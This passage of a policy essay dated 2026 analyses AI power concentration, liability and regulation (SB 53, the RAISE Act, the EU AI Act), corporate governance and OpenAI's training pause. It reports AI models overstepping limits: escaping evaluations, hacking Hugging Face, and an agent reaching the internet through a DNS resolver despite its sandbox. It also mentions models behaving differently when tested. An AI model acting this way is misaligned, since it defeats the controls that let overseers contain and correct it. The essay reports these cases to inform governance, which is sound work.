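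A rich user can do more with the same free model. AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, a person with $1,000 could pay for 21 attempts, and a ministry with $10 million could pay for more than 200,000.

AI spending is concentrated in a few companies and countries. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in October 2026. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it overstates what they will soon have running. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives a narrower figure, with another $745 billion expected in 2026. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing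 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Despite all this spending, open models are so far only a few months behind the leading ones. The spending may still matter more than that lag suggests, because whoever owns the computers decides how many copies of a model work on a problem at once.

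### Models and findings behind closed doors

These lags all start from the day a closed model became available to outsiders, so they leave out companies' private use. In November 2026 Anthropic published results on *lattice cryptography*, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers, and according to The Record, the results came from an internal Claude model. If a company uses a model for two months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after that, the company's real lead over the public is five months.

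AI companies give only selected outsiders access to some models. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release and offered it for defensive work. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before a comparable open model, GLM-5.3, arrived within about five months. GLM-5.3 is slightly weaker, trailing Mythos Preview by five points on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI now also requires organisations to register for its models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

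The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that restricted access can protect the public from lone attackers. But restricted access also means that a company chooses who gets better AI than everyone else, and a government that wants access can pressure the company to grant it.

A company can also withhold a discovery. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography. They had told the US government about them and saw no immediate threat to the public. This secrecy keeps the weaknesses from thieves, but it leaves two companies and one government with knowledge that could help them read other people's secrets. They may not have it to themselves for long, because a rival with an equally good model might find the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned that month that nobody can assume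 such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

### What a few months are worth

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leaders are moving. One way to measure ability is by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work. If that length doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months on this measure, and that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one. The table keeps the lag at 4.4 months and changes only the speed of progress.

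| Doubling time | Length of the leader's tasks, compared with the best open model's |
|---|---|
| 11 months | 1.3 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 2.75 months | 3 times |
| 1 month | 21 times |

An advantage of 1.7 would hardly let anyone overpower a country. In the last row, when an open model could do a day's work unaided, a closed one could do a month's, counting only working days. This arithmetic underlies Cotra's warning that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI does the research.

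Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also finds that the length of tasks that open models can complete has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. Open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued, but that probably won't happen, since following a leader is easier than overtaking one. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep learning to do new things.

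Defence against lone attackers depends on whether flaws can be fixed before open models catch up with closed ones. If an open model gains a dangerous skill five months after a closed one, and defenders with early access need three months to fix the flaws it can exploit, they finish before attackers can use it. If hospitals with old equipment need a year, they are exposed for seven months. An article on Lawfare calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on security instead. This is reasonable advice for software, but less so for biology.

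### Who has misused AI so far?

Published cases give some idea of who uses these tools. Google's security researchers reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, and that Iranians used them most. The hackers mostly did routine work such as research, translation and fixing code, and the researchers saw no new kinds of attack.

By November 2025 states were doing more with AI. Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented passwords. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that in August 2026 suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in another Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber defence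 to governments, so it has a reason to stress such threats.

Criminals use AI to make money. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and covert propaganda campaigns, and that most had added AI to old methods. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. Anthropic thought one person could now do the work of a gang. Of the cases in these reports, this one best supports the fear of individuals. In September 2026 the security specialist Adrian Sanabria (2026) still found, in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, that attackers mostly used AI for tasks such as writing phishing messages and cloning websites, because old security flaws still worked well enough.

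A few lone attackers have used AI to prepare physical attacks. Las Vegas police found that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. According to US prosecutors, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also used an AI chat program to research explosives. Each bomber killed only himself, and neither case shows that the bomber needed AI to find this information.

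In a July 2026 incident recounted by Booz Allen Hamilton, an AI model escaped from a test, found new software flaws and broke into another organisation's live network, with no human attacker involved.

### Why published cases mislead

These reports show what investigators caught and chose to publish, which may differ a lot from what happened. Suppose 100 state-backed groups and 1,000 criminal gangs misuse a company's models. Intelligence agencies have told investigators what to look for from the state-backed groups, so they catch half of those but only 2% of the gangs. They would then report 50 state-backed groups and 20 gangs. A reader would conclude that state-backed groups were the main culprits, even though gangs outnumbered them ten to one.

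States may also be missing from a threat report because a skilled intelligence service can hide its identity or run its own model. A government that legally buys AI to watch its citizens is a customer, so the report would probably not count it. The company is also unlikely to report that its own chief executive had misused its best model. Lone attackers are usually discovered after they have acted, when police search their phones.

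The largest gap in the evidence concerns open-weight models. AISI points out that people can run these models on private systems where nobody can monitor their use. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to use them to direct teams of hacking agents. As open models improve, attackers have more reason to leave the services that might catch them, so published cases could fall even as misuse rises. Investigators could gather better evidence from victims by examining a random sample of attacks and recording who was behind each one and which model they used.

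### Which trend is faster?

Dangerous capability is spreading and concentrating at once. AISI's December results show both trends. Open models lag about as far behind as they did in July, but they can now carry out attacks that they couldn't in the summer. The largest companies are also buying most of the new computers, and the best models do some of their work before outsiders can use them. The measurements in the following table would show which trend is moving faster.

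| Measurement | Sign of faster spread | Sign of faster concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of open models on private tests | Shorter | Longer |
| Length of tasks the best closed model can do, divided by the same for the best open one | Closer to 1 | Higher |
| Time between a company's first use of a model and its public release | Shorter | Longer |
| Share of AI computing capacity that the five largest owners control | Lower | Higher |

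When progress speeds up, the two rows can move in opposite directions. If open models' lag fell from four months to three while the doubling time fell from six months to two, the leader's advantage would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. The second row is then the better guide for someone worried about coups. For someone worried about lone attackers, both rows matter less than what the best open model can do against a well-defended target, which AISI's simulated networks only partly test.

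Outsiders can estimate most of these figures, but only the companies know how long they use a model before releasing it. Unless they publish this information or let an inspector see it, the public could think the companies' private lead is stable when it is growing.

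## Laws that make companies bear the harm they cause

A company can profit from a risk when it keeps the savings and other people suffer the harm. Courts can reduce that profit by making the company pay after a disaster, and regulators can do so by fining it for taking the risk.

### Liability, fines and insurance

Suppose an AI company could save $50 million by skipping a safeguard, but this would add a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cost other people $100 billion. Their expected loss is $100 million. If nobody can make the company pay, a selfish company skips the safeguard. If it has to pay for all the harm, skipping the safeguard costs it $100 million on average to save $50 million, so it keeps the safeguard even if its directors care nothing for outsiders.

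Now suppose the company could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected loss is then 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million. That is less than the $50 million it saves, so it skips the safeguard. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*, meaning it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, so liability only partly deters it. Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth more than a trillion dollars, but much of that value would vanish after a disaster, when victims were trying to collect. Some disasters would also cost more than any company could pay. At the roughly $8 million per death that Righetti uses, an epidemic that killed a million people would cost $8 trillion.

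A fine for skipping the safeguard doesn't depend on a disaster happening. If inspectors have a 25% chance of noticing the omission, the fine has to satisfy

fine > saving ÷ chance of detection = $50 million ÷ 0.25 = $200 million

If the company also expects to lose $20 million through liability, a fine above $120 million is enough. Better inspection also lowers the fine needed. With an 80% chance of detection, a fine of just over $62.5 million would deter the company even without liability.

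Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with a company that can't pay. If the company had to buy insurance for the full $100 billion, its insurer would expect to pay out $100 million more without the safeguard and would raise the premium by at least that much. The insurer would also have a reason to send its own inspectors. But an insurer that could survive such a claim is hard to find. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these now provide about $16 billion, and the act limits the operators' liability beyond that.

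All of these calculations depend on knowing that the risk is 0.1%, but nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster that precisely. A court also can't compensate anyone for human extinction. This is the main argument for testing a model before release and blocking it if it fails, since a regulator can then act without putting a price on the disaster. But testing can delay a useful model, or block it if the test is badly designed.

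### Auditors who told the truth

Inspection only helps if the inspectors are honest. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

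Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but 59% actually did. According to Duflo and colleagues, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that their incentives were the problem.

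The factories' average emissions then fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and had disconnected almost 10% of the plants for some time in the year before the study. Honest audits might achieve much less where the regulator lacks this power. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so nobody can tell which mattered most, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's government adopted the new system in 2015.

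Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether an AI model would help someone make a virus. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. But the conflict of interest is the same whenever an AI company chooses and pays the people who assess it.

### Does punishment deter companies?

The wider evidence is less encouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of laws, inspections and punishments for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that pools research on social policy. Most of the average effects that could be calculated were reductions in crime, but few were statistically significant, and some were increases. New laws seemed to deter companies modestly, though only in studies that compared different companies or places at one time. Studies with weaker methods tended to find larger effects, so the true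 effects may be smaller than the averages suggest.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, looked at which measures worked alone. Only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and the result was not consistent. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend *responsive regulation*, in which a regulator starts with advice and warnings and escalates to harsher penalties if a company doesn't cooperate.

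These findings are compatible with the deterrence calculation. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually run little risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. In the invented example, a $10 million fine with a 25% chance of detection would cost the company $2.5 million on average, so the company would still skip the safeguard. A study of that fine would correctly find no effect. The research is therefore better evidence about the penalties governments have tried than about penalties large enough to outweigh the gain.

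### The laws in December 2026

In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

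Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Employees who work on safety can report dangers to the state, and a company that punishes one of them for doing so may have to prove in court that it would have acted the same way without the report.

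New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a similar one in Illinois. The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them from theft and reduce serious risks.

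| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Computing used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Strictest duties generally over 10^25 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers of any size |
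| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are far too small to deter the company in the invented example. With a 25% chance of detection, a $1 million fine would cost it $250,000 on average, while skipping the safeguard saves it $50 million. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer that fails to register pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. At the same odds of detection, a fine would have to exceed $200 million to outweigh the saving. The European fine of 3% of revenue passes that threshold for any company with annual revenue over about $6.7 billion.

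Fines are only part of the deterrent under SB 53. The law leaves other laws in place, so victims can still sue, and a company that publishes a false safety report could also lose customers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is mainly meant to generate evidence, because a government that regulates too early may lock in useless rules and one that waits may act too late. That is a sensible purpose for a first law, but SB 53 lets companies write their own safety plans, so a company with an undemanding plan can comply without being safe.

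The computing threshold of 10^26 operations may also exclude some of the world's best models, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can't change them itself.

### The first test

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when AI models escaped from an evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California did not think the incident met the threshold for mandatory reporting.

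The definitions explain how this could happen. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late changes to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million. A regulator would want to learn from near misses because a similar incident might cause harm next time.

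OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

New York has had less time to prepare. Its new oversight office was still small in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration site on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The public will learn little from the incident reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026).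 California also exempts its reports, but it must publish an anonymous annual summary. Keeping reports secret stops attackers from learning about a flaw, but it also spares the company embarrassment.

### Compulsory testing

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules that go beyond disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Under the proposal, outside experts would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

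The power to stop a release would solve the problem of the judgment-proof company, because a company's ability to pay doesn't matter if it can't release the model. Given what happened in Gujarat, it matters a great deal who would choose and pay private testers. If AI companies could shop around, the most lenient testers would get the most work, even if they all had government licences.

The list of dangers also omits secret loyalties, so a model that was secretly loyal to a chief executive might pass all four tests. Amodei worries about companies that "capture the state" and recommends more separation of power inside AI companies, but he treats this as a separate problem. Testing before release would also miss a model that the company used only in-house, unless the law counted internal use as a release. Anthropic has an interest in the details too, since it can afford tests that a smaller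 rival might struggle to pay for, which is a reason to check the proposal carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

California lawmakers introduced several stricter bills on 7 December 2026. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes one that would place independent auditors inside AI companies, where they could see models before release. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) describes another, SB 27, which would limit the share of computing a company could spend on AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and let the government slow the growth of AI's abilities. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, fearing that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

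### A ban and a lawsuit

Some people want to stop AI development instead of making it safer. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

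A ban makes most sense to someone who shares Christiano's doubt that anyone knows how to control a superintelligence, because a fine for omitting a safeguard is pointless if no safeguard exists. A mistaken ban would do serious harm by delaying medicines and other benefits, and a vague definition of "precursor" could give officials power over much ordinary software.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco with a similar aim, according to the insurance trade publication Claims Journal. They are seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

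Unlike damages, a court order could take effect before a disaster. But since 2004, California's main law on unfair competition has required private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the worst harm has not happened yet. A judge may also hesitate to settle a question of national policy that Congress is still debating. The suit could still be useful if it forced the companies to hand over internal documents about the risks, as tobacco litigation did.

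### Breaking up AI companies

In the nineteenth century, American companies began combining into trusts that controlled whole industries. Congress responded in 1890 with the Sherman Act, which is still the basis of American antitrust law. Its first section prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing. The second prohibits monopolising a market, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly shutting out rivals. Being large is legal, and so is winning a monopoly with a better product. When a company breaks the law, courts can order it to change its conduct or, in extreme cases, break it up, as the Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911.

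Such a case would be hard to win against a model developer today. OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, Google competes with both, and the best free models are only months behind. A case against computing providers is more plausible because Google, Amazon and Microsoft control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Google also develops frontier models, while Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in developers that rent computers from them.

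People who favour breakups argue that smaller companies would have less money for lobbying and less chance of gaining the commanding lead that Kastner's coup plot depends on. The opposing argument is that breakups create more racers, which usually makes a disaster more likely in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Breakups also weaken liability. If the company in the invented example split into two that could each pay $10 billion, each would expect to lose $10 million instead of $20 million by skipping the safeguard.

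The effect of a breakup depends on which businesses are separated. Splitting one AI laboratory into two adds a competitor to the race, but separating a cloud business from a laboratory may not, and it would remove the owner's power to deny computing to rival developers. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that no regulator exists. If every developer had to pass the same tests before release, companies would gain less by skimping on safety, and having more competitors would be less dangerous. This is a reason to introduce testing before any breakup.

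Antitrust enforcement is also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had kept its monopoly illegally, but in September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. During those five years, chatbots grew from a novelty into a serious rival to search.

### Regulatory capture

In 1971, George Stigler gave an economic explanation for the regulatory capture that Stross fears. Suppose a weak rule costs each of 300 million people $1 and earns five companies $60 million each. A citizen has little reason to spend time fighting over $1, but each company can hire lobbyists and still profit. The companies are therefore likely to win, although the public loses as much as they gain.

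AI legislation gives some support to this theory. SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 after eight of California's members of Congress opposed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. New York's first version of the RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to *New York § 1422* (Counsel Stack, 2026), and fines in the final version start at $1 million. Some of these changes may have been honest compromises to get a bill signed. Even the original fines would have been much too low to deter the company in the invented example, so lobbying can't be the whole explanation.

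A shortage of experts makes it easier for companies to capture their regulators. *Trust but Verify* lists the later jobs of some of its contributors. One writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports. None of these moves is improper, but a regulator who may want a job at an AI company next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

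Gujarat's reform offers a partial remedy, because it worked without requiring more virtuous auditors. New York has adopted one element of it, perhaps unintentionally, by making large developers share the cost of the office that oversees them, so the office doesn't depend on winning any one company's business. Random assignment and surprise checks would be natural additions. Several enforcers also help, since a company that has won over one state's regulator may still face another state, the EU or a private lawsuit.

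Companies can also appeal to the federal government for relief from state laws. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). One national standard would spare companies from following fifty different ones. But if that standard were weak, California's stricter bills would have little effect. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

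### Slow laws and companies that leave

Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI changes completely in that time. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, it would grow about 20-fold during the two years a law might take to pass. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits only from 2030, to give the new profession of AI auditor time to grow.

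A legislature can save time by setting the aim of a law and letting an agency update the details. But this gives companies more reason to try to capture the agency, because a single official could then weaken a rule without a public vote. Rules written quickly may also focus on the wrong things. Amodei says that with Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules, requirements of little value can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. A company can correct its own policy in a week, but a bad law may last for decades. One compromise is to have emergency rules expire unless the legislature renews them.

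The threat to move abroad is weaker than it sounds for companies that sell to the public. The EU's rules apply to any model on the European market, wherever its developer is based, and New York's cover anyone who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model even partly in the state. A company that earned $5 billion a year in Europe would be foolish to give that up to avoid a $50 million safeguard. Companies sometimes delay a product in Europe, but most want the customers eventually.

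Market access gives governments much less control over a company that keeps its best model to itself. The company could train the model in a country with no such law, use it only in-house and sell nothing that California or the EU could block. Its private lead would also be the most useful kind to someone planning a coup. The main obstacle to avoiding the law this way would be that most of the world's new AI computing capacity is in the United States, and a datacentre is much harder to move than a head office.

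## Self-restraint by companies and agreements between rivals

How a company handles a model it uses only in-house depends mostly on the restraints it has placed on itself and on whether anyone else can enforce them.

### Charters, trusts and foundations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*, companies whose charters name a public purpose alongside profit. Delaware law, which governs both, requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated purpose. This protects directors who turn down a profit but doesn't force them to do so. Only shareholders can sue over a bad balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares, which means a $20 billion stake in a private company worth a trillion dollars. Once the shares trade on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough, but courts will usually accept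 any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. Shareholders can also vote to drop the public benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI, a Nevada company, gave up its status in 2024, according to CNBC.

Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. Those directors would have less reason than an investor to object if a safe decision cost billions. But the trustees can't overrule the company on a particular model, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without their consent. Only the company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, so the public could not sue if the trustees stopped doing their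 job.

OpenAI's parent, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation, has stronger powers on paper. It appoints and can remove all of the business's directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured further conditions, and they can act if OpenAI breaks them. Directors must ignore shareholders' profits when deciding safety and security questions, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model.

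The foundation is less independent than this suggests. Most of its directors also sat on the board of the business, and its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, which made up about 26% of the company at the time of the restructuring. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If halting a release cut that valuation by a tenth, an owner of 26% would lose about $36 billion that it could have given to charity.

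Formal control may also fail when people test it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left OpenAI with almost no employees. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

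### Safety policies and whistleblowers

Most leading developers publish a policy on dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features that many of these policies share, including conditions for halting development and some form of outside oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" ability also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for revenue, can accept or reject the advice, and the board's safety committee oversees their decisions.

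California makes large developers follow the plans they publish, but a company can rewrite its plan. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, as Time magazine reported. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while rivals carried on. The same reasoning leads both companies to race in the two-developer game, and a promise that lapses when rivals don't match it can't change the game's outcome.

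Employees are often the first to know that a company has broken a promise. They can lose their jobs for saying so, and until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements also put departing staff at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. California's protection for safety staff covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the danger, but not reports to an outside evaluator.

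### OpenAI stops training

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent was training on a search task. Its developers thought it had no internet access, but it sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent barriers. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

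OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the pause. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour.

A company can pause without a law, at least when it would fall only slightly behind its rivals. At the rate of progress Mozilla estimates, if a company paused for 11 days, its models could do tasks about 5% shorter than a rival's models could. After a six-month pause, the rival's models could do tasks more than twice as long. No leading developer has tried a six-month pause alone.

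The timing also suggests that publicity mattered. This was OpenAI's second pause in under three months, and the first followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which had drawn worldwide attention. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that, months before that attack, OpenAI employees had warned managers that nobody was monitoring the new models well enough in tests. They were reportedly told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. OpenAI apparently put the schedule first while only insiders knew of the danger.

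### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the day the pause ended, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

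The researchers deny wrongdoing. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak says that talking to METR was his job but that OpenAI objected to how he did it. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

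Outsiders can't tell who is right. An AI company has secrets worth protecting, and a well-meaning safety researcher could mishandle them. But here the employer defined what was sensitive, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, the dismissals do harm even if they were fair, because a colleague who can't tell what the three did wrong will find it safest to tell METR nothing.

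### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, by contrast, argued in 2026 that it didn't need to pause while its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Readers of such a report have to trust the company's evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and didn't think it adequately supported its conclusion. Much of the case rested on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

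In November METR concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping. Five days later Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

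METR's review supports the case for voluntary oversight, since Anthropic opened its records to a critic that then contradicted it in public. But Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, because details of how to automate research would speed up the race between developers. However, a company would give the same reason if the evidence were merely embarrassing, and only someone who has read the redacted passages can tell whether it is true.

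### What the largest companies admit

AI developers at least discuss these dangers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked whether the world's largest listed companies, most of which use AI rather than develop it, do the same. They searched 539 public documents from the top 100 companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900, looking for acknowledgement of any of 24 risks. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none. They estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, with a range from 54% to 70%.

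The companies mostly mentioned risks that could lead to lawsuits or theft, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Hardly any mentioned power concentration or a race that sacrifices safety, two risks that experts had ranked among the most severe. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

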